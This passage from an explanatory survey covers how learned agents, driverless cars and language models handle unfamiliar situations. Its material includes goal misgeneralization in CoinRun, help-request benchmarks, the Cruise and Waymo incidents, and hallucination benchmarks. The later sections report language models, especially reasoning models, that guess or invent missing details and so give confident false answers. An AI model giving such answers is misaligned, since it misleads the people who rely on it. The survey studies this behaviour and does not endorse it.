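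Asking at random works better because it spreads the requests over the level. Suppose a level takes 100 steps and the agent passes the coin during steps 41 to 50. If it asks at random on 20% of steps, the chance that the expert controls at least one of those ten steps is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

If the agent makes all 20 requests at the wall, the expert controls none of the ten. One move by the expert may not get the coin, but it gives the agent a chance it would otherwise miss.

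### Looking for the misplaced coin

The researchers next tried a novelty detector called Deep SVDD, which trains a network to map familiar inputs into the smallest possible sphere and scores a new input by its distance from the centre. One version used the screen image and another used the weak agent's internal features. The feature version clearly beat the confidence triggers, while the image version barely did, perhaps because the coin takes up so few pixels. Neither beat random asking. The feature version triggered requests for help throughout the level, but Trinh and colleagues found no link between these requests and the appearance of the coin, so it may have helped for the same reason as random asking.

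To find out how much better an agent could do, the researchers trained two more policies for asking the expert for help. They trained these on the test levels themselves, with the expert available, which a designer could not normally do. Both policies did far better than every other method. The one that saw the screen asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The one that saw only the weak agent's features asked on 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent. It tended to ask near ledges, where many of the coins happened to be and where the expert could choose the right jump.

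Trinh and colleagues conclude that the weak agent's features do not represent the coin, because the agent never needed to recognise it to earn reward. If so, no trigger based on those features could respond to a misplaced coin. The mentor guarantees avoid this problem by assuming an accurate measure of the distance between situations.

The policy may have used ledges simply because they were enough, so its behaviour is only indirect evidence that the agent's network did not respond to coins at all. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would miss a coin it could not see. Their own agent missed the coin less often, so its network probably responded to coins a little. The ledge policy also shows that an agent can ask for help at useful moments without detecting what has changed, although this policy had to practise on the new levels to learn where help was useful.

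### Learning when to hand over control

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) turned this experiment into a general problem called Yield and Request Control (YRC). A novice has mastered its training tasks but will face different ones in use. A *coordination policy* decides at every step whether the novice or an expert is in control. The designer has to produce this policy without access to the expert or the new tasks. The policy can use the novice's internal features, but it receives no information about how the expert makes decisions.

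The score subtracts a penalty for each step under the expert's control. Suppose the expert typically earns 10 points in 100 steps, or 0.1 per step, and the user sets the penalty at half of that, 0.05 per step. If the novice reaches the coin with 40 steps of help, it scores 10 − 40 × 0.05 = 8 points. If the expert plays the whole level, the score is 5. The researchers averaged performance over a range of penalties because users differ in how much they value an expert's time.

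The designer also has to choose a threshold without seeing the new tasks. Danesh and colleagues do this by simulating the situation on the training tasks, with the trained novice as the expert and a deliberately undertrained copy as the novice, and keeping the threshold that works best. The undertrained copy should be about as weak as the trained novice will be on the new tasks, so the designer needs an estimate of how badly the trained novice will do there.

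Their benchmark, YRC-Bench, has 19 environments: three grid mazes, 11 video games and five simulated robot-arm tasks. They compared 23 methods, including confidence triggers, Deep SVDD with various inputs, and random asking. No method was best in more than three of the 19, and random asking again beat more sophisticated methods in several environments.

As an upper benchmark, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train coordination policies on the test tasks with the expert present. In one robot task, packing pairs of objects into boxes, the weakest of these policies scored 0.83, compared with 0.73 for the best ordinary method. The relative gap was larger in the other four robot tasks, at least 21% in each. Ordinary methods came close to the benchmark in only three environments, two of them grid mazes.

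Danesh and colleagues then replaced one part of the ordinary methods at a time. Choosing the threshold on the real test tasks helped little in most environments, except CoinRun. Replacing the threshold rules with the policies learned on the test tasks brought substantial gains in 10 of the 19. They conclude that the rules in current methods are too simple. But the learned policies were also trained with the expert and on the new tasks, so the comparison does not show how much a more complex rule would help without that training.

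Confidence triggers beat Deep SVDD in 10 environments, although Deep SVDD had done better when the coin was moved. The benchmark's version of CoinRun goes from easy levels to hard ones and does not test moved coins. On a hard level, the novice often has difficulty choosing the next move, and a confidence trigger measures that difficulty.

All these methods need an expert on call. *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift* (2026) argues that an expert is rarely available when a shift occurs, and describes an ensemble that retrains itself on its members' combined choice of action. This can help when a sensor fails and some members do not depend on it. But the members of an ensemble trained only with coins on the right would probably all choose to run right even when the coin was elsewhere, and retraining would reinforce the error.

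### Training on more varied levels

A designer can also reduce the error directly. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin much more reliably.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied how many such levels are necessary. In one of their games, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top-left corner of a maze. If the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of levels and the best possible return is 1, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that stops when the average return is within 0.01 of the best possible may therefore produce this mouse. In the experiments, ordinary training on randomly sampled levels needed the two goals to be separated in about 10% of levels in two of the games, and in about 1% in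 a third.

Their alternative selects levels by *regret*, which here compares a policy π with the best possible policy for a level θ:

G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

V is the expected return. If the best policy would earn 0.9 in a maze with moved cheese and the corner-seeking mouse earns 0, the regret is 0.9. In an ordinary maze, the regret is close to 0. An adversary that searches for high-regret levels will therefore select mazes with moved cheese much more often than they occur in the original sample. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if a policy's worst regret is within ε of the lowest achievable, its average return is within ε of the best on any mixture of the available levels.

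Existing methods only approximate this ideal. The strongest one in the study creates new levels by editing old ones and calculates the exact best return for each. It worked at every nonzero share of separating levels tested, down to one in 100,000. Designers usually cannot calculate the best return, so they have to estimate it from the agent's most successful attempts. With these estimates, the same method did worse than ordinary training in a game where the mouse collects keys to open chests. The best return was hard to estimate in levels with few chests because the agent rarely achieved a high return there by chance.

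More varied training requires no expert during use, but the designer must be able to generate levels that separate the two goals and must reward the right behaviour in them. Searching for high-regret levels can find a rare one that the designer never thought of, if the generator can produce it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest asking for help as a possible approach when no level available before deployment separates the goals.

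### Whether alarms come in time

An alarm improves safety only if it leads to a useful action before the harm occurs. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024), in *Can you trust your Agent?*, tested this with a simulated robot arm that moved a box to a target and succeeded in 99 of 100 ordinary runs. They doubled the box's dimensions, made it 20 times heavier, replaced it with a sphere, placed it near the edge of the table, or made it move. They ran the simulation 100 times with each change and counted a run as dangerous if the object fell to the floor, or onto the table from more than 10 cm. Between 12 and 68 of every 100 runs were dangerous, depending on the change.

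Three novelty detectors scored well on the usual measure, averaging an AUROC of about 0.90. To find out how early an alarm had to come, the researchers replayed each dangerous run and froze the arm at earlier and earlier steps until the box no longer fell. Freezing the arm early enough could have prevented 151 of the 198 accidents. The detectors raised an alarm early enough in only 52% to 65% of dangerous runs, averaged over the five changes. They also raised alarms in 81% to 85% of harmless runs.

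Many of these false alarms correctly detected something new. The heavy box was new to the arm, for example, but 70 of the 100 runs with it were harmless. The fallback also limited how many accidents an alarm could prevent. With the moving box, freezing the arm could have prevented only 27 of 68 accidents, even with a perfect detector.

The threshold also matters. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) introduced nine kinds of fault into a simulated lunar lander and compared eight detectors. The detector with the best AUROC, 0.87, raised an alarm an average of 272 steps after the fault began, when only 334 steps had remained. Its threshold was the highest score from a held-out set of normal runs, so even clearly unusual scores often stayed below it. Another detector, with an AUROC of 0.84, took 49 steps.

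Detection reduces harm when a good fallback is available, but the system may have to use the fallback often. In *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026), a learned controller for an electricity network hands over to a conventional optimisation program when its uncertainty is high. At one setting, the program took over 61.5% of the time and removed 88% of the excess cost from violating the network's operating limits. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) uses a simpler fallback, in which a robot arm locks its joints after an alarm. Without this stop, 83 of 180 runs with faults left the region the designers had defined as safe. The stop can also interrupt runs that would have gone well, and the policy needs retraining before the arm can finish its task.

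*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) proposes a method that measures novelty in the policy's own features to reduce needless alarms, because novelty there predicts failure better than novelty in the camera image. The method also measures uncertainty about the next action and combines the two signals. In CoinRun, both would probably miss the coin.

A monitor with separate information about the task could do better. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) considers robots that fail smoothly, for instance by confidently putting an object in the wrong place. One of its two detectors looks for erratic changes in the planned actions, so it would miss such a failure. The other uses a vision-language model to judge, from a task description and a video, whether the robot is making progress. In the game, the description would state that the aim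 is to reach the coin, even if the agent's features did not represent that aim. But a lack of progress takes time to become clear, so the warning may also come after the mistake.

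## Two driverless-car incidents in which caution failed

A driverless car has to carry out its fallback in traffic, where stopping, moving and waiting for advice can all cause harm. In San Francisco in October 2023, a car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged her along the road while trying to pull over. In the same city in December 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis blocked streets during a power cut, some while waiting for remote staff to confirm that they could cross junctions where the traffic lights were out.

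### Approved conditions and safe stops

A driverless car's operational design domain is the set of conditions it was built for, such as certain roads, times of day and weather. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approves the domain. Safety claims hold only inside it, and Hodge and colleagues note that it can be hard to recognise when a system has left the domain.

If the car leaves its domain or develops a serious fault, it falls back to a *minimal risk condition*. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the name is misleading, because stopping this way might not be the least risky option.

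Cruise ranked faults by how well the car could still drive. With a moderate fault, the car would pull over to the side of the road. With a worse one, it would slow gradually and steer away from places such as intersections. With the worst, it would stop quickly in its lane. Moving out of traffic before stopping is sensible as long as the car can also detect what is around and underneath it.

Neither incident began with a car obviously leaving the conditions it was designed for. Investigators found no hardware or software fault in the Cruise car, and Waymo had designed its cars to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops.

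### How a frontal collision became a side impact

Cruise (2024) commissioned the most detailed account of the first incident from Exponent, an engineering consultancy, and filed it, partly redacted, with the California Public Utilities Commission. At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, the Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light. A pedestrian crossing ahead of them against the signal walked through the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the Cruise car's path.

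| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at about 22 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car starts to brake and steer |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over |
| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel speeds triggers a fault response |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, about 20 feet (6 metres) further on |

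The Cruise car correctly tracked both the pedestrian and the Nissan until the first collision, and the paths it predicted for them were consistent with the two colliding. But its planning software checked only whether either of them would cross the car's own path.

Exponent calculated that the car would have had to request braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact to avoid hitting her, and concluded that a human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman, a driverless-car safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that the car had time to stop and should have treated events in the next lane as a warning. If it had braked as soon as the Nissan hit her, it would have had about two seconds to spare.

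After the first collision, the car's software identified the pedestrian only intermittently. By the time the car braked, the software had detected only that something was in the road ahead. The poor identification did not affect what the car did after the impact, because Cruise had programmed its cars to treat any object they hit as a person unless it was a vehicle or something similarly large. The design included no similar caution about where the car had hit the object.

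The software located an impact from the object's tracked position just before contact. By then the pedestrian was so close that the car's body hid all but her raised leg from its lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light. The leg was bent out towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact.

A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but the rules for a side impact only required the car to stop in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not treat its position as a valid stopping place. The car started moving again a twentieth of a second after it had stopped, and dragged the pedestrian at up to 7.7 mph.

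Her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them. Her body resisted the car's motion and made a wheel slip, and the car ended the manoeuvre in response to the mismatch in wheel speeds. That check worked because it did not depend on recognising a person, but it took four seconds after the car began to move. Without it, according to Koopman, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet.

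### Choosing a fallback when the picture is doubtful

The safety of pulling over depended on the car's understanding of its situation, which was wrong about both the pedestrian and the lane. Even with the same poor tracking, the car would have done much less harm if its rules had required it to stay still whenever it was unsure where it had hit a presumed person. The pessimistic agents described earlier choose actions this way, by considering the worst situation that the evidence still allows.

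The car could also have waited for help. Remote staff connected to it within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what had happened, but by then the car was already pulling over. Koopman recommends a short wait for remote staff after any detected collision, even if the car blocks traffic. Exponent concludes that an attentive human driver would have known that some impact had occurred and would not have driven on without investigating.

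Pulling over is reasonable after a minor collision with another vehicle, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash or obstruct an ambulance. The case for it is much weaker when the car has just hit something that it presumes to be a person, because a few seconds of obstruction does far less harm than driving over someone. Cruise had designed the manoeuvre to move its cars out of active traffic, and Koopman suggests that the heavy criticism it had faced when its cars stalled and blocked streets may have influenced the design.

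The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, partly because, it said, Cruise had not told it about the dragging. In November, Cruise recalled 950 cars. According to NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, Cruise described the defect as software that could make a car pull over after a collision when it should have stayed put. Cruise never regained its permit to operate without a human driver (California State Assembly, *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*, 2026), and General Motors later stopped funding the service.

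### Hundreds of cars with the same question

Waymo's cars did stop and ask for help. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that a car that is unsure how to proceed asks remote staff for advice, but they do not take over the driving. At a dark traffic light, the car may ask them to confirm that it is safe to cross, and it waits until they answer.

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut that began with a fire at a substation darkened about a third of San Francisco. In answers to the utilities commission, Waymo (2026) gives this sequence:

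- From noon, some traffic lights were out, and the cars crossed those junctions without notable problems.
- At about 3 p.m., Waymo began recalling cars because its own facilities were losing power.
- At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose well above their usual level, and answers slowed. Some cars stood at dark junctions while they waited.
- At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its taxi service and sped up efforts to park or recall the cars.

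Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published three days after the power cut, reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Neither account gives the number of requests they sent. The closest figure is for stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside help. The 829 Waymo cars that spent time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. had 1,593 such stops. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, so at most 63 needed someone to retrieve the car.

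These stops are an imperfect measure of the requests. Waymo points out that some stops had other causes, such as congestion or other drivers' behaviour, and that some of the retrieved cars were parked out of the way. Cars may also have waited less than two minutes for many of their answers.

The effects on traffic were still serious. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that a supervisor at a city hearing in March described video of fire trucks and buses stuck behind Waymo cars. Some of the cars blocked one another, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order, according to a comment from Stanford CIS. City dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved and were on hold for 53 minutes during one call, according to the California State Assembly. The county transportation authority (SFCTA) reports that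 Waymo attributed the slow answers on its hotline for emergency services to the same surge in requests.

The authorities and Waymo differ in emphasis. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that a Waymo representative acknowledged a "small number of instances" in which the company's cars obstructed emergency vehicles. Mayor Daniel Lurie said he had phoned Waymo's chief executive to have the cars removed immediately.

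### Why the requests arrived together

A remote team can serve many cars if the cars run into difficulty at different times. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of 800 cars needs a one-minute answer about once every 100 minutes. On average, eight cars need an answer at any moment. If their difficulties are independent, the number will rarely exceed 17, so a team of 20 can cope.

Now suppose that a power cut makes each moving car ask for help once every ten minutes. The team can answer 20 requests a minute, the number that 200 moving cars produce. The fleet therefore settles with 200 cars moving and 600 stopped, each waiting about half an hour. Every car is following a reasonable rule, and the demand for help has risen only tenfold.

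The surge happened because every car in the affected area met the same unfamiliar situation, dark traffic lights, and ran similar software. Many of them therefore sent the same request to Waymo's remote staff within a short period. The guarantees for agents with a mentor assume prompt answers, which the staff could not give once so many requests had arrived together.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and called the event an "operational management failure". The timeline partly supports this view. Waymo had signs of the power cut five hours before the surge, although its cars were coping at first. Once the surge began, Waymo took almost an hour to suspend the service.

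Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, so that it can act sooner. It can also mark a whole region as being without power, which gives the cars there more information and reduces how often they need to ask. One decision by staff can thus replace hundreds of separate confirmations, but a mistake in that decision could affect hundreds of cars at once. These changes address power cuts, but a different unfamiliar situation that affects many cars at once could still produce a surge of requests.

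### Did waiting prevent other harm?

Waymo says its cars wait to avoid entering a junction when they should not, and that it introduced the checks out of caution when its service was new. The checks had worked in smaller power cuts. A collision at a dark junction could kill someone, so a delay of a few minutes may be worthwhile even if the checks seldom reveal a problem.

Waymo does not say how often the remote staff told a car not to cross, so it is unclear how much harm the checks prevented. Most of the stopped cars eventually drove on by themselves, which suggests that the checks often confirmed what the car would have done anyway, though some cars may have needed the advice. Waymo's decision to let its cars proceed "more decisively" in future implies that it now considers some of the checks unnecessary.

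The value of waiting also falls as the queue grows. A car that gets an answer in ten seconds causes little delay, while one that stands in a junction for half an hour may obstruct a fire engine. A fixed rule to wait for confirmation does not account for this. A better fallback would have a time limit, after which the car would move to a safer stopping place if it could identify one. That condition matters because neither stopping nor moving is a safe default in every case. The Cruise car should have stayed still, while the Waymo cars needed to clear the junctions.

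### A stalled fleet in Wuhan, and new rules

A fault in a shared system can also stop many cars at once. On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 driverless taxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the Chinese city of Wuhan, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reports that a suspected system failure triggered safety stops, leaving some passengers stranded on an expressway. There were minor collisions, but police said nobody was injured. In response, China suspended new licences for highly automated cars and told local governments to strengthen their safety reviews, according to an abstract of Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026).

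California adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. Previously, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a company's permit. It can now also limit the size of a fleet, or where and when it operates. Since July, companies have had to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, and officials can order a company to keep its cars out of an area. A company's *safety case*, its documented argument that the system is acceptably safe, must describe what triggers a request for remote help and how quickly staff respond. The 30-second limit does not apply to these requests from the cars.

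Companies must also report each *immobilisation* and state whether it involved several of their cars at once. According to the California State Assembly, an immobilisation is a stop in an active traffic lane after which someone has to retrieve the car or drive it, in person or remotely. More than 96% of the long stops that Waymo logged during the power cut would fall outside this definition, because those cars eventually drove on by themselves. The utilities commission's separate count of stops of two minutes or more includes them.

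## Language models that answer when they should decline

A language model can usually decline a question safely, whereas a driverless car that stops in traffic can cause harm. Yet when asked about things they never learned, models often invent plausible but false answers, which researchers call *hallucinations*. Early evidence suggested that models already had much of the information they needed to avoid hallucinating.

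Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), at the AI company Anthropic, studied models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. The larger models were fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, but calibration got worse when the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above". Kadavath and colleagues also had models answer open questions and then give the probability that each answer was true. These probabilities helped separate right answers from wrong ones, especially in the larger models.

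The main results concerned *pretrained* models, which have learned only to predict text. The pretraining loss is a proper scoring rule. The models also see most of their training text only a few times, so they probably have less opportunity than image classifiers to become overconfident by memorising their training data. Companies then turn a model into an assistant through *post-training*, which rewards replies that people or automatic checks rate highly. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that the model's expected calibration error (ECE) on part of a multiple-choice test rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 after it.

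### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain separately why pretraining produces false statements and why post-training does not remove them.

For pretraining, they compare producing valid statements with judging whether a given statement is valid. Half the statements to be judged come from the training text, which the theory assumes to be free of errors, and half are random errors. A language model can act as the judge if it calls a statement valid whenever it gives the statement a probability above 1/|E|, where E is the set of plausible errors. With V as the set of valid statements,

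share of errors in the model's output ≥ 2 × (share of wrong judgements) − |V|/|E| − δ

δ measures the model's miscalibration at that one threshold. It should be small after pretraining, because otherwise the model could lower its loss just by rescaling its probabilities. Each birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is about 0.003. If the model misjudges 10% of birthday statements and δ is zero, at least 19.7% of the birthdays it produces are false.

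Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can learn one only by seeing it. Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing to estimate how many birthdays the model has missed. In this method, the share of items that appear exactly once in a sample approximates the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

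An earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Vempala, did not include a notion of truth. *Innovation* (2026) explains that this version counted anything the source documents could contain as a fact, so a model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating whenever it produced a true statement missing from Wikipedia. The 2025 version instead starts by dividing statements into valid ones and errors.

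These results do not make hallucination inevitable. A program that looks up answers in a fixed database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates, although it is a poor model of ordinary text. Post-training could move a model towards saying "I don't know" when it lacks an answer, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers use to compare models discourage this. Most of these tests credit only right answers, so even a poor guess has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave at most partial credit.

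They propose stating a confidence target t in the instructions for each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. This is a form of Chow's rule, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points (the paper gives 2, which does not match its formula). A model with a 30% chance of being right on each of 100 questions would earn about 30 points by always guessing under ordinary marking, but would lose about 180 with the 3-point penalty.

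Kalai and colleagues want existing benchmarks to adopt such targets, because a separate hallucination test would do little to offset the many tests that reward guessing. If the target is stated, one model can also do best at every level of caution by answering more or fewer questions as t changes.

### Does the scoring explain the guessing?

Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing raises test scores, but they report no experiment in which changing the scoring changed a model's behaviour. Developers may not train on the benchmarks directly, and other parts of post-training could also encourage guessing. For example, people who rate replies may prefer confident ones. Users may also abandon an assistant that often declines, which would give companies a reason to tolerate guessing however benchmarks score it.

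Penalties for wrong answers do not suit every task. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis supports them for factual questions, but its *AA-Omniscience* (2025) notes that in other work, such as coding a new feature, an attempt that might fail can still be useful. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that sorting replies into right, wrong and "I don't know" ignores how serious an error is and leaves out other ways of expressing doubt, such as omitting a detail or asking a question.

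Like Chow's rule, the remedy depends on calibration, because a model that assigns a false answer a probability of 0.95 would still give that answer at t = 0.9.

### A test that penalises wrong answers

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that Artificial Analysis built to measure both knowledge and restraint. The test began with 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software. Each question has a short, definite answer, such as the heating value of a type of coke. The model has no search tool and is told to admit when it does not know, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer".

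Another model marks each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of replies in these groups, then

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among replies that were not correct. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, 5 partially and 30 wrongly, and declines 25. Its accuracy is 40%, its net score is 10, and its hallucination rate is 30/60, or 50%.

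When the test appeared in November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero. Later models scored much higher. In December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The net score is the accuracy minus the share of wrong answers, so 12% of replies were wrong. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the 21% of replies that were not correct, which is 12/21, or about 57%. Because the published figures are rounded, the true rate could be between about 51% and 63%.

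The same calculation also holds for two earlier models with more precise figures. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 had equal net scores, and their accuracies and hallucination rates imply a net score of 43.4 for both. The table compares models from late 2025 with these later ones. Its shares of wrong answers are calculated, as are all net scores except those of Claude 4.1 Opus, Gemini 3 Pro and Fable 5.2.

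| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | −6 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | about 0 |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 81% | 49% | −10 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53% | 88% | about 41% | 13 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.4% | 63.6% | 22.0% | 43.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.2% | 72.6% | 23.8% | 43.4 |
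| Claude Fable 5.2 (v1.1) | 79% | about 57% | 12% | 67 |

The figures for Gemini 3 Pro come from The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The figures for Fable 5.2 come from a revised test of 3,000 questions, made after Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. The revision lowered most models' scores, so an easier test does not explain the improvement since 2025, but the rows are not strictly comparable.

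Fable 5.2 gave far fewer wrong answers than Claude 4.1 Opus, the leader at launch, although its hallucination rate was somewhat higher. Most of the improvement in net score therefore came from its greater knowledge.

### What a high hallucination rate means

A model can have a high hallucination rate without being overconfident. The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total of wrong answers and declined questions, so it can differ widely between two perfectly calibrated models that both answer only when they are 90% sure. If one model is that sure about 50 of 100 questions, it gets 45 right and 5 wrong and declines 50, for a hallucination rate of 5/55, or 9%. If the other is that sure about 90 questions, it gets 81 right and 9 wrong. Its rate is 9/19, or 47%, because it has fewer questions left to decline.

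Fable 5.2 resembles the second model. It was right in about 87% of the cases where it gave a right or wrong answer. Under the net score, a wrong answer subtracts as much as a right one adds, so answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. Whether the model guessed too often depends on how it did on the questions it was least sure about, which the published totals do not show.

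Fable 5.1 gave 1.8 percentage points more right answers than Fable 5, and 1.8 points more wrong ones. The extra answers left its score unchanged if a wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains, and would have lowered it under any heavier penalty for errors.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates on the current test, about 4% each. Versions of Fable 5.2 have the three best net scores, the lowest of which is 64, so neither Gemini model scores higher than 64. At a 4% hallucination rate, that limits their accuracy to about 66%, which means they must decline or only partially answer about a third of the questions or more.

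Which kind of model is more useful depends on how much harm an error does. Suppose a restrained model has an accuracy of 60% and a hallucination rate of 4%, so it answers 1.6% of questions wrongly. If each error loses 1 point, the restrained model scores about 58 and Fable 5.2 scores 67. If each error loses 3 points, the restrained model scores about 55 and Fable 5.2 scores 43. This assumes that neither model changes its behaviour when the penalty changes.

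### Why knowledge and restraint come apart

A model's accuracy depends on how many facts it has learned, while its hallucination rate also depends on how often it declines to answer when it lacks the relevant fact. Among the open-weight models that Jackson and colleagues tested, larger ones were generally more accurate but did not consistently hallucinate less. Claude 4.5 Haiku had learned much less than GPT-5 but declined far more often when it lacked the answer.

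A model can easily achieve a low hallucination rate without knowing much. A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of 0% and a net score of 0, which would have put it fourth of the 36 models at launch. None of the models did this, and the one that declined most often still attempted 42% of the questions. On the current test, LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest hallucination rate, at 8%.

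TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reported a hallucination rate of 91% for that model. Developers can change a model's restraint substantially between releases. OpenAI cut the rate from 92% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% in GPT-6 Astra while accuracy rose by 4 points, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). Greater knowledge alone could not easily explain the lower rate, because knowing more tends to raise a model's hallucination rate if its caution stays the same.

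These differences weaken the claim that benchmark scoring forces models to guess, because companies that competed on much the same leaderboards in 2025 released models with very different hallucination rates. The results fit a milder claim, that right-or-wrong scoring encourages guessing but developers can train against it. They also suggest that telling a model to admit ignorance is not enough, since most models in 2025 guessed despite such instructions. But the instructions did not state the size of the penalty for a wrong answer, so they did not fully test Kalai and colleagues' proposal.

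At least one prominent leaderboard now gives models credit for declining rather than answering wrongly. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes an overall index in which accuracy on this test counts for 10% and the complement of the hallucination rate for 5%. The second component can lower the score of a model that answers more questions correctly and makes no new errors. Suppose a model with Fable 5.2's results learned the answers to some of the questions it now declines, amounting to 1% of the test. Its accuracy would rise from 79% to 80%, which adds 0.10 points to the index. But its wrong answers would now make up 12/20 of the replies that aren't correct instead of 12/21, which subtracts 0.14 points, for a net loss of about 0.04. The net score does not have this problem.

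The test has other limits. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the original questions, which could favour related models, and all the questions are in English. Developers could also train on the questions Artificial Analysis has published, but there is little sign of this. Across 86 models in October 2026, average scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points.

### Questions that have no answer

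Every question in AA-Omniscience has an answer that some expert would know. People also ask questions that nobody could answer as written, such as how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, without mentioning the dog's weight. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some lack essential information or rest on a false premise, and others have no known answer or concern events after the model's training.

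The researchers tested 20 models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all of which newer models have since replaced. They measured how often each model abstained on questions that called for it. A reply counted as abstaining if it said "I don't know", expressed doubt, asked for clarification or pointed out what was missing. A small language model judged the replies and agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

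Results varied greatly between datasets. Models did almost perfectly on one set of questions with no known answer, but almost never abstained on a set of medical questions with missing details. Model size made almost no difference on average, even between Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters.

Training models to reason made them worse at declining to answer. A *reasoning model* writes out intermediate steps before its final answer, and its developers typically reward it for reaching correct answers in subjects such as mathematics. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two such models with the ordinary models they were made from and found that the reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average. They did worse even on mathematics, where the researchers had deleted the information before the final question to make the problems unsolvable. The reasoning models often invented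 the missing information and gave a definite answer.

The researchers also varied how much one of these models could write before answering. With longer reasoning, it answered solvable problems more accurately but abstained on unsolvable ones only as often as before, or less often. The same experiment with o1 gave mixed results.

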